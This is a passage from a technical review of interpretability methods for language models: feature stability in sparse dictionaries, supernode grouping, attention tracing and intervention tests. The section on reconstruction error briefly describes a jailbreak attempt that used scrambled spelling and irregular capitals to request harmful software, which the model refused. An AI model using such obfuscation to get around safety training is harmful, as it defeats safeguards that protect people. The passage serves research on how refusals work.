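However, a feature that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise. Suppose one run learns three orthogonal features, and another run learns a feature that lies equally between them. Its cosine similarity with each of the three is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, so it has no match, although it lies in the space they span. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* presents evidence that this happens in GPT-2. The unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the subspace they spanned in one run accounted well for the unstable features in other runs.

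A test on synthetic data showed that this mechanism is enough to produce instability. The researchers generated data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The researchers caution that this does not prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. When features are unstable for this reason, a claim about the group that spans the subspace can hold even though claims about individual features in the group do not.

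More training does not solve the problem. The unstable share in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training a large dictionary several times takes a lot of compute, and most people who build graphs use a ready-made one. Lim and colleagues therefore tried to predict stability from six statistics that a researcher can calculate from a single training run, including how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% with firing frequency alone.

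The best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder vector and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because crowded regions seem to offer more ways to place the features.

The matches seem to be real, and not just neighbours that fall within the 0.7 threshold because the region is crowded. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, whereas the correlation with the second-closest candidate was at most 0.03. However, firing on the same tokens does not establish that two features have the same effect on the model.

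A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. It did worse than chance on GPT-2 until Lim and colleagues rescaled the six statistics to that model's own averages and spreads. They did not test the classifier on transcoders, so anyone using it on the nodes of an attribution graph should first validate it on two transcoders trained with different seeds.

### Splitting and absorption

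Changing the size of the dictionary also changes its features. In *feature splitting*, a feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how a feature for the word "bank" might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. This split is helpful because it separates two meanings, but other splits separate contexts that make no difference to the researcher's question.

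Ameisen and colleagues found no active feature common to all twelve of their "during" prompts, and they regard this as an example of splitting. They also found that the "during" features seemed to become narrower as the dictionary grew. Each feature may still have a clear meaning, such as one kind of context that calls for "during". A smaller dictionary would have broader features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

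Splitting makes graphs harder to compare. If one "say during" feature is active on the first prompt and another on the second, the two graphs share no node at that step, even though the model may be doing much the same thing on both.

*Feature absorption* leaves gaps in where a general feature fires. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which fails to fire on "short" because a feature for the word "short" fires instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this because absorption reduces the number of active features. Without absorption, the dictionary would need two active features on "short", one for the word and one for its first letter. If the decoder vector of the "short" feature also includes the direction for an initial S, that feature alone can represent both.

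A reader of the resulting graph could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the first letter of "short". To test for absorption, researchers train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that detects the concept directly from the model's activations. If the probe detects an initial S where the general feature is inactive, and a second, active feature has a direction that partly aligns with the probe's, that second feature has probably absorbed the concept.

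### Whether there is a correct set of units

Instability and splitting both raise the question of whether there is one correct set of features. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do not find such a set. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* summarises their work as showing that features vary with dictionary size and that features from different dictionaries can be merged.

Barez and colleagues explain the theoretical side of the problem. Suppose that a model's activations really are sparse sums of true features:

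$$\mathbf{h} = D^{*}\mathbf{z}^{*} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

The columns of $D^{*}$ are the directions of the true features, $\mathbf{z}^{*}$ lists how strongly each is present, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is noise. The features are *identifiable* if training recovers $D^{*}$ and $\mathbf{z}^{*}$, apart from the order and scale of the features. Classical results guarantee this when the directions are close enough to perpendicular. In a language model, many directions probably overlap too much for this guarantee to apply, and different sparse combinations of features can then produce the same vector. Some concepts may also occupy several dimensions, with no single correct choice of axes.

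One reply is that a decomposition can be useful without being unique. Ameisen and colleagues say that interpretable concepts exist at different levels of abstraction, and that researchers need different levels at different times. Two dictionaries might divide the information about Texas into different features, yet both could show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Texas before it answers "Austin".

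This reply is convincing for claims that can hold in any reasonable dictionary, such as the claim that information about Texas contributes to the answer. It is not convincing for the claim that the model has exactly three features for Texas, or no feature for southern states, because such a claim depends on the dictionary and may fail in another one. Usefulness also doesn't justify a decomposition that gives the wrong causes. If two readable dictionaries predict different effects for the same change to the model, at least one of the predictions is wrong.

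### Nested and pooled dictionaries

*Matryoshka* SAEs are designed to provide several levels of abstraction in one dictionary. The features are arranged in nested groups, each containing the previous one, up to the full dictionary. Training requires each group to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest group has few features, which favours general ones, and the features added in larger groups can be more specific. In principle this should reduce absorption, because if the smallest group has no feature for "short", its feature for an initial S has to fire on that word.

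Ameisen and colleagues mention these SAEs as a possible remedy for features at the wrong level of abstraction, but their own CLTs have no such levels. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests a related design, HierarchicalTopK. It trains one dictionary to reconstruct activations with different numbers of active features, so the strongest few have to give a reasonable reconstruction without the others. The results for GPT-2, at similar levels of sparsity, were:

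| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The nested design was much more stable than TopK but explained slightly less of the variance. In a transcoder, a similar loss would put more of the computation into error nodes. The comparison supports using nesting to get more reproducible features, but it did not measure absorption, so it does not show whether nesting also reduces gaps in general features.

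Pooling avoids the trade-off in the table but requires extra training runs. The researchers collected features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that less reproducible directions can still help with reconstruction.

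### Grouping features into supernodes

With these remedies, researchers still need to combine similar features in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues group features into supernodes using a criterion that suits the claim they want to examine. They may group features that fire in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar incoming and outgoing edges. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. In the DAG graph, the supernode for an initial D contains six features, and the supernode for an A in second place contains one.

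The edge from a source group $S$ to a target group $T$ is a weighted average:

$$A_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

Here $A'_{t,s}$ is the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ as a share of all the input to $t$, and $f_t$ is the fraction of that input from outside the target group. Features count for less under this weighting if they receive most of their input from other members of their own group.

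Suppose the target group has two features. The first gets 60% of its input from the "Digital" group and nothing from its own group, so its weight is 1. The second gets 10% from "Digital" and 80% from the first feature, so its weight is 0.2. The edge from "Digital" to the group is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.2} \approx 0.52$$

An unweighted average would be 0.35, which would understate how much of the input from outside the group comes from "Digital".

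Grouping the same features differently can change the steps the model appears to take. If the researcher puts the two target features in separate boxes, the diagram shows a strong edge of 0.6 from "Digital" to the first, another of 0.8 from the first to the second, and a weak edge of 0.1 from "Digital" directly to the second. The model now appears to take an extra step, although the underlying graph hasn't changed. Either diagram may be reasonable, depending on whether the two features have different roles.

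People usually choose the groups after seeing the graph, when they already have an explanation in mind. They can put a feature with several meanings into a group because one of them fits, as happened with the "synergy" feature and Michael Jordan, and they can leave features that don't fit the explanation out of the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues describe the process as "inherently somewhat subjective" and say it probably loses information. They tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no automatic method produced all the kinds of group they needed.

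Readers can judge a diagram better if it comes with a list of the features in each group and the reason for including them. It also helps to fix the groups before testing them, because researchers could otherwise change the groups until an intervention gives the expected result.

### Grouping features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes about five *probe prompts* with a similar structure. For the Dallas question, these include "A state in the United States is Texas". The software records where each feature is most active in each probe, and fixed rules assign the feature to one of four roles:

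- It detects one particular word.
- It detects a family of related words.
- It responds diffusely to a relationship or context.
- It promotes a word that is about to appear.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

Checking a feature on several prompts can clarify what it represents when a single prompt is ambiguous. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is most active on "is", so it could simply detect that word. On the probes, it also fires on "the" and "as", and "capital" comes next at all of these positions. The software therefore labels it "Say (capital)".

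For the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. The resulting subgraph had a replacement score of 0.53 by Neuronpedia's definition. A human-annotated version with 21 features in five groups scored 0.30. The automatic version scored higher mainly because it includes more features. Its score is weak evidence that the features are in the right groups, since moving a feature between groups would not change the total influence passing through the grouped features.

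Swap tests provide better evidence about the groups. To change the answer from one state's capital to another's, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for the first state and amplified the corresponding groups for the second. They counted a success if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. As a control, they used random features from outside the relevant groups, with the same number in each layer.

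They could intervene on groups for the entity in the question, the intermediate step, the answer, or any combination of these. Their headline results take the most successful of the seven combinations for each pair and also search for a suitable strength. The table adds the best result from using one combination at one strength throughout:

| Task | Pairs | Best combination for each pair | One combination throughout | Random features |
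|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a US state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups had more chances to succeed than the random ones, which had three attempts per pair as well as the search for a suitable strength. These extra chances cannot explain the large gaps in the first three tasks, because a single fixed combination also did far better than random features there. The influence of the chosen features does not explain the result for states either, since highly influential features selected without regard to their groups succeeded on only 4.2% of pairs.

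The only comparison with human grouping uses Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. The automatic groups redirected the answer to Austin in 40 cases and the human groups in 38, which is close to a tie. The comparison varied only the Dallas groups, because no human annotations existed for the other states. The automatic method is much faster than a person, taking 14 to 24 minutes per entity on one GPU.

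Failed interventions can also reveal misleading labels. In one test, the researchers intervened on the groups labelled "company" to try to change the model's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of the company behind Oculus. The model produced "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of "Palmer", the founder's first name. The researchers infer that these groups mostly represented products.

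A successful swap shows that a large group of features can push the output in the expected direction, but not that every member belongs in the group or that the edges between groups are right. Birardi and Paulo tested one small model on short, two-step factual questions in English. They adjusted the rules on pilot graphs and did not measure how much the results depend on the exact thresholds. When they tried a French prompt, the groups were incoherent until they added French function words to the rules.

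## Finding what the graph leaves out

Even a graph made of stable, well-labelled features explains only the parts of the computation that it contains. A standard attribution graph omits whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, why attention heads attended where they did, and every feature that stayed inactive. Any of these can determine the answer even when the rest of the graph looks convincing.

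### Reconstruction error

A path traced back from the output stops at any error node it reaches. Ameisen and colleagues call the unexplained computation "dark matter". They still found a readable mechanism in their main examples, but not on one prompt.

That prompt was an attempt to get round the model's safety training by asking for harmful software in scrambled spelling and irregular capitals. The model refused. Features related to refusal were active where the reply began, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This does not surprise them, because a transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike typical prompts. It still limits the study of such attempts, since many of them rely on unusual text.

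An error node probably contains some concepts for which the dictionary has no feature. It may also contain signals too weak to reach a feature's threshold.

The errors can matter a great deal to the model's behaviour even when they make up little of the variance. Marks and colleagues' SAE circuits, for example, depended heavily on residual-stream errors that made up only a small part of the variance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the readable part of such a circuit depends on a remainder that nobody has interpreted.

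What the errors contribute is less clear. They might carry information that no feature represents at any layer, or an early stage of something that a feature represents a few layers later. A researcher could test this by removing an error node in the original model and then resetting the later features to their usual values. If this restores the model's output, the error mattered mainly through those features, and the graph is missing an intermediate step but not the whole path.

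Larger dictionaries reduce the errors but don't remove them. Ameisen and colleagues varied the number of features in the 18-layer model's dictionaries from 300,000 to 10 million and describe the gains in graph scores as large but diminishing. Changing the architecture may not help much. With 360 active features per token in each version, Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer version scored only 0.04 higher than their per-layer version on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness. Ameisen and colleagues found a much larger gain from the cross-layer architecture on their single prompt, although the models and training methods differ.

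When errors block a trace, a researcher can rewrite the prompt in ordinary words. The new graph might show how the model recognises a plainly worded harmful request, but not how it recognised the original scrambled one. Another option is to trace neurons instead, but the resulting circuit is larger and harder to read.

### Frozen attention

An attention head turns the vector at the current position into a *query* and the vector at each position it can attend to into a *key*. The dot product of the query with a key gives an *attention score*, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. An attribution graph treats these weights as fixed, so it cannot show why a head gives more weight to one token than to another.

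On some prompts, the main thing to explain is why the model chose a particular token, and an attribution graph can leave this out. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features for "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and directly to the logit. These edges show that the model said "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that the model picked it because that name had followed "Aunt" the first time.

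Researchers call this behaviour *induction*, and the heads responsible for it *induction heads*. They had already explained it in two-layer models using earlier methods, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph could seem like a step backwards.

The same failure matters more in a multiple-choice question. The model is asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers B. The graph traces this answer to features connected with the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues had to look outside the traced path to find three features that fire on the correct answer to such questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial.

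Each edge also sums the contributions of all the attention heads that carried information along it, so even a reader who suspects that the decision happened in attention can't tell from the graph which heads to examine.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain attention scores. They start from the fact that a score depends on two vectors, one at each position, and is linear in each of them:

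$$s_{q,k} = \mathbf{x}_q^{T}\,W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_q$ is the residual stream at the position that attends, $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the residual stream at the position that may receive attention, and the matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. If an SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$s_{q,k} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i^{q}\,a_j^{k}\,\left(\mathbf{v}_i^{T}\,W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j\right) + \text{terms with a constant or an error}$$

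Here $a_i^{q}$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the attending position, $a_j^{k}$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the other position, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ are their decoder vectors. Each term is a *QK attribution*, the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs for a single head, so the software sorts them by size. Many models use rotary positional embeddings, which make the score depend on the distance between the tokens, so the formula needs an adjustment for them.

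To connect the scores to the graph, Kamath and colleagues calculate *head loadings*, which measure how much each head contributed to an edge. For two features in adjacent layers, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

$$\sum_h a_s\,a_t\,\left(\mathbf{v}_t^{T}\,O_h V_h\,\mathbf{v}_s\right)\,\alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The source feature $s$ is at position $p_s$ and the target $t$ is at $p_t$. The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what head $h$ copies, and $\alpha_h$ is its attention weight between those two positions. Each term of the sum is one head's loading.

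This calculation is impractical when the features are several layers apart. With 16 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, so five layers allow 17⁵ (about 1.4 million) routes, before counting routes through different token positions. Cross-layer transcoders don't solve this. Kamath and colleagues therefore use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge passes through more than one head in succession.

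This loses the advantage that transcoders had over SAEs, because edges through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The researchers had also tried keeping transcoders and adding sparse features for the attention layers, but errors built up in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the graphs. For now, a researcher has to choose between a clearer account of the MLPs and a clearer account of attention.

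### What the attention traces found

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new traces split induction into two steps. At "Sally", some heads attend to an earlier title because query-side features for a first name match key-side features for titles such as "Mr." or "Aunt". This gives "Sally" features that mark it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally".

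Kamath and colleagues tested the second step by intervening on the model. They removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only from the calculation of the attention scores, and only in the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. This is better evidence than removing the features everywhere, which would also have changed the information the heads carried.

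They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the name. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough, which is consistent with that explanation. A trace that attributes the effect to one head may therefore miss others that would compensate if that head were changed.

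The multiple-choice trace also became more informative. The heads that carry information about option B tend to attend to anything with a "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers report that they validated this mechanism by suppressing those features on the tokens of option B and, in some runs, adding them to option A or C.

But the trace still does not reach the historical knowledge. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945, in the context of the war's end, with features for the question itself. Kamath and colleagues could not trace this step further because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. Explaining the attention extended the trace back by one step, and reconstruction error now limits it.

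When the prompt asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when it asks whether the colour is red, the model answers "No". Surprisingly, Kamath and colleagues did not find clear evidence that the model first works out "yellow" and then compares it with the stated colour. In the graphs for both prompts, the features that lead to the verdict receive strong input from the word "banana", and the small differences between those inputs don't explain why the verdicts differ.

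The difference was which heads carried the information. What the researchers call *concordance heads* attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, while *discordance heads* attend to it when the colour doesn't. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums. Given 18+5=23, they responded to the interval between the numbers, again without clear evidence that the model had calculated the answer first.

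A standard graph would have supported the wrong explanation here, or none. But these are case studies on one model, and Kamath and colleagues say more work is needed to establish what kinds of properties the heads can check.

QK attributions also explain a head's attention scores better than its attention weights. Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, with scores of 5 and 1. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.98. If the second token's score were also 5, the first token's weight would fall to 0.50, even though its own score and the pairs that contribute to it would stay the same. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may therefore have to explain why it did not attend to the others. Attributions for the other tokens are available, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

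### Sparse units in place of attention layers

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University treats attention as Ameisen and colleagues treated MLPs, by training a sparse network to imitate it. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)* describes a network with many small attention units, of which only a few are active on any token. Unit $i$ computes

$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}^i = A^h X\,\mathbf{w}_v^i$$

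The matrix $X$ has one row for each token, and $\mathbf{w}_v^i$ maps each row to a single number. The attention pattern $A^h$ then takes a weighted average of those numbers. A sparsity function sets most units to zero, and each remaining unit adds one fixed vector to the output, scaled by its value. A Lorsa unit can therefore be a node in a graph, much like a transcoder feature. An ordinary head is harder to use as a node because it can carry many kinds of information at once.

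Units in the same group share an attention pattern. In OpenMOSS's example settings for Qwen3-1.7B, each layer has 65,536 units, of which at most 256 are active on a token. The layer has only 16 attention patterns, so 4,096 units share each one. An explanation of where one unit attends therefore also applies to the rest of its group, and only what the unit reads and writes is specific to it.

In February 2026 the team introduced *complete replacement models*, which combine Lorsa units with transcoders. The training code is in OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*. The graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that Lin and colleagues announced two months later use these models. In these graphs, triangles represent attention units and circles represent transcoder features. When a user selects a triangle, the viewer lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, singly and in pairs, as Neuronpedia's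 *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains.

This is the easiest way for an outsider to examine attention in a graph, because it needs no new training and runs in a browser. But a Lorsa layer is a second approximation of the model, in addition to the transcoders. Its attention patterns are learned and may not match those of any head in the original model. OpenMOSS recommends starting the training from the model's own attention weights, which helps, but the patterns can still drift from the original during training. The Lorsa layer also adds reconstruction errors, and similar errors led Kamath and colleagues to give up sparse replacements for attention. Anyone who uses these graphs should check how much of the influence comes from error nodes before relying on the triangles.

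### Retraining the model to attend to fewer tokens

It is also possible to simplify the attention itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, add a gate to every connection between two tokens in every head. An open gate leaves the ordinary attention weight unchanged, and a closed one sets it to zero. The model learns when to open each gate, with the probability

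$$P(\text{gate open}) = \sigma(\mathbf{q}_i^{T}\mathbf{k}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_j$ are the query and key, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss near a chosen target. If the loss rises above the target, accuracy automatically counts for more.

After this training, the small model GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections, and the larger OLMo-7B used 0.44%. Loss rose slightly in both, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B.

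To see whether this makes graphs easier to explain, Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and the sparse GPT-2 and built ten pruned graphs. For each edge, they froze one attention component at a time and measured how much of the edge disappeared. Accounting for 90% of an edge's attribution took 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. The time per graph fell from several hours to several minutes because the software can skip closed gates, which contribute exactly nothing.

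On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", the graph has a direct connection from features for "large" to the output "small". Accounting for 80% of this connection took more than forty attention heads in the original model and five in the sparse model. All five read from the same token and write to the last position, and features for "opposite" and "large" shape their keys. Kamath and colleagues had found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit". When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to offer synonyms of "petit". In both studies, the idea of an opposite affects where the heads attend, through the keys in the sparse model and through the queries in Haiku.

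The weakness of this remedy is that it changes the model under study. The sparse model has a similar loss, so it predicts text about as well as the original, but it was trained to do so with fewer connections. Its five heads therefore don't explain what the original did with forty. The method suits a developer willing to use the sparse model in place of the original. The evidence from attribution graphs also comes only from GPT-2, because training a cross-layer transcoder for OLMo-7B was too expensive.

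### Inactive features and contrasting prompts

A graph contains only the features that are active on its prompt. This keeps the graph to a manageable size, but it relies on the assumption that inactive features play no part in the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found a clear exception in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but inactive features have no nodes in the graph.

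An ordinary trace cannot find features that have been suppressed to zero. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1. When the prompt contains a known name, the feature receives 4 from features of the question and −5 from features for the name. Its total input is −1, so its activation is zero. For an unknown name, the −5 is missing and the activation is 4. On the known-name prompt, the inactive feature has no outgoing edges and no influence, so raising the pruning threshold would not restore it to the graph. The graph also omits the known-name features' role in suppressing it, and may therefore rank them too low.

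Ameisen and colleagues can still recover the information by calculating an inactive feature's incoming edges in the usual way. They can add such a feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters, but it is hard to choose from tens of millions of inactive features.

Their solution was to compare prompts about known and invented people, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and to examine features that were active in at least one prompt of a pair. A researcher can apply the same method to other questions:

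1. Write two prompts that are as similar as possible but lead to different behaviour.
2. List the features that are active on one and inactive on the other.
3. Repeat with other pairs, and keep the features that differ in the same way each time.
4. Add these features to the graph in which they were inactive, and look for strong negative edges into them.

The third step matters because the two members of a single pair differ in many irrelevant ways. For example, features for basketball will also separate Jordan from an invented person. Comparing groups of related features is safer than comparing individual ones because of feature splitting.

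To contrast prompts, a researcher needs some idea of what to contrast. If nobody tries an unknown name, the "can't answer" features stay hidden. Ameisen and colleagues would like a method that doesn't depend on a guess, and suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on. This would find a feature that only one other feature suppresses, but it could miss a feature that several others suppress at once.

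Studying connections across many prompts can also miss inhibition. Many of the weights between features have no practical effect, and one way to filter them out is to keep only pairs of features that are often active together. But if one feature consistently prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so this filter would discard an important connection.

### Signs that the decisive step is missing

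High completeness and replacement scores don't rule out these gaps. Both scores count only error nodes as missing, not frozen attention patterns or inactive features, so a reader has to look at the particular path.

Before reading the graph, it helps to list the facts and intermediate decisions the answer must have depended on. For the history question, the model must have connected 1945 with the end of the war. If the graph has no node for that connection, the decisive step is probably missing, however strong the path to "B" is. A related check is whether the same diagram would fit a different answer. If reordering the options would change only the letter in the diagram, the diagram explains how the model copied its choice but not how it made that choice.

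A strong edge directly from an earlier word to the same word in the output suggests that the graph has left out a step involving attention. A pair of prompts with opposite answers and nearly the same features, as in the bananas example, suggests the same. The reader can also replace a word in the prompt with a neutral one and rerun the original model. If the answer changes but the graph gave that word little influence, the word may have acted by directing attention or by keeping another feature inactive.

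Reconstruction error is easier to spot if the reader checks the nodes that matter and not just the average. If a refusal feature gets most of its input from error nodes on the request, the graph cannot explain the refusal, even if the rest of the graph has little error. The reader needs the unpruned graph to check this.

Inactive features are the hardest omissions to detect. The best clue is an answer that depends on the model not doing something, such as refusing, expressing doubt or correcting a false premise. The graph of such an answer is rarely enough without the graph of a similar prompt on which the model did refuse, express doubt or correct the premise.

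## Testing a traced path by intervening on the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so a path traced in it is only a hypothesis about the original model, even if the labels are clear and there are no obvious gaps. To test the path, a researcher changes a feature in the original model and checks whether later features and the output change as the graph implies. Some of these changes are almost certain to occur even if the path is wrong, so the researcher has to know which results count as evidence.

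### Turning a path into predictions

One path in the DAG graph runs from "Analytics" features to a feature for an A in second place, then to "say DA_" features, and on to the token "DAG". If the original model works this way, suppressing the "Analytics" features should weaken the second-place A feature and the "say DA_" features, and make "DAG" less likely. It should have little effect on the features for an initial D, which depend on the word "Digital".

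Ameisen and colleagues tested the DAG graph this way. They set every feature in a group to the negative of its original value and measured the total activation of the other groups. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for that word's letter. The "say DA_" group weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as expected if it combines the two letters.

A researcher can also test whether two paths are separate. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts at the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the other group. This is evidence that the two paths run in parallel.

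### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder contributes to the MLP outputs of many layers, and an edge in the graph sums those contributions. Changing what the feature writes to one layer would therefore test only part of the edge. However, adding or subtracting the feature's decoder vector at every layer along the way as the model runs can count the same effect twice.

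Suppose a feature contributes 1 unit to the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, and the original model's layer-3 MLP produces its unit only in response to the unit from layer 2. If a researcher removes the feature by subtracting 1 at each layer, the output at layer 3 falls by 2 instead of 1, because the subtraction at layer 2 already makes the layer-3 MLP produce 1 unit less. The excess can grow over further layers.

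Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with *constrained patching*, which fixes the changed MLP outputs in advance:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a new value for the feature and a range of layers in which to apply the change.
3. For each layer in the range, calculate how the new value changes what the feature writes there, and add that difference to the recorded MLP output.
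4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these adjusted values, and let the MLPs in later layers respond normally. Keep the attention patterns frozen throughout.
5. Measure the later features and the logits.

If the researcher multiplies the feature's activation $a_s$ by $M$, the adjusted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

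where $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ is the recorded output and the last factor is the feature's decoder vector for that layer. Setting $M = 0$ removes the feature's contribution. Setting $M = -1$ reverses it, which is a change twice as large.

In the example above, the outputs at layers 2 and 3 now each fall by exactly 1, because the layer-3 MLP cannot respond to the change at layer 2. But no MLP inside the range can pass on an effect, so a range that ends too late blocks the later steps the researcher wants to test. If the range ends too early, much of what the feature writes stays in place.

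The "Analytics" features show this compromise. They act on "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and later, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of suppressing them to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extended towards the final layer. They attribute the decrease to the method itself, because the intermediate features can't change when the range covers all of them.

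*Iterative patching* lets effects spread inside the range. After changing a feature, the researcher recalculates the other features that read from the affected layers, then injects the resulting state into the model at the end of the range. This captures more of the feature's total effect, but errors can accumulate through repeated encoding and decoding. It is also a weaker test of a path, because the transcoder rather than the original MLPs determines how the effect spreads within the range.

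### The effect that is nearly guaranteed

Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention is frozen, an intervention on A is nearly certain to confirm its direct effect on B. The intervention relies on the same vectors and attention patterns used to compute the graph's edge. The researcher adds a multiple of A's decoder vectors, which the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry to B's position, and measures the result there with B's encoder vector.

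If the range covers every layer from A up to B, and the normalisation is also fixed, the change in B's input is

$$\Delta h_B = (M-1)\,A_{A \to B}$$

where $A_{A \to B}$ is the edge in the graph. In the earlier invented example, setting "Analytics" to zero must therefore switch off the feature for an A in second place. The original model's MLPs have no part in this calculation, so the result would be the same even if they worked quite differently from the transcoder. If the range ends before B's layer, the MLPs in between can alter the result, which is why it is only nearly guaranteed.

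The step from B to C is different because the original model has no feature B, only MLP neurons whose output B is supposed to imitate. Suppose C receives 2.0 units from B and 0.5 directly from A. Setting A to zero guarantees a fall of about 0.5 in C. The graph implies a further fall of 2.0 because B has switched off, but this will happen only if the neurons respond to the loss of A as B does. A total fall of 2.5 supports the path, while a fall of 0.6 means the path has failed at this step, even though B switched off as expected.

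Suppressing B itself would not test the step from B to C, because C would then be the feature affected directly. An intervention therefore tests the path only from the second step onwards. The output needs the same care. The "Analytics" features have a direct edge to the "DAG" logit, so some fall in that logit is guaranteed too. The predictions for the DAG path differ in how much they test:

| Measurement after suppressing "Analytics" | Expected result | Value as evidence |
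|---|---|---|
| Feature for an A in second place | Falls | Very little, because the direct edge nearly guarantees it |
| "say DA_" features | Fall | Good, after subtracting any direct effect |
| Logit for "DAG" | Falls | Good, after subtracting the direct effect |
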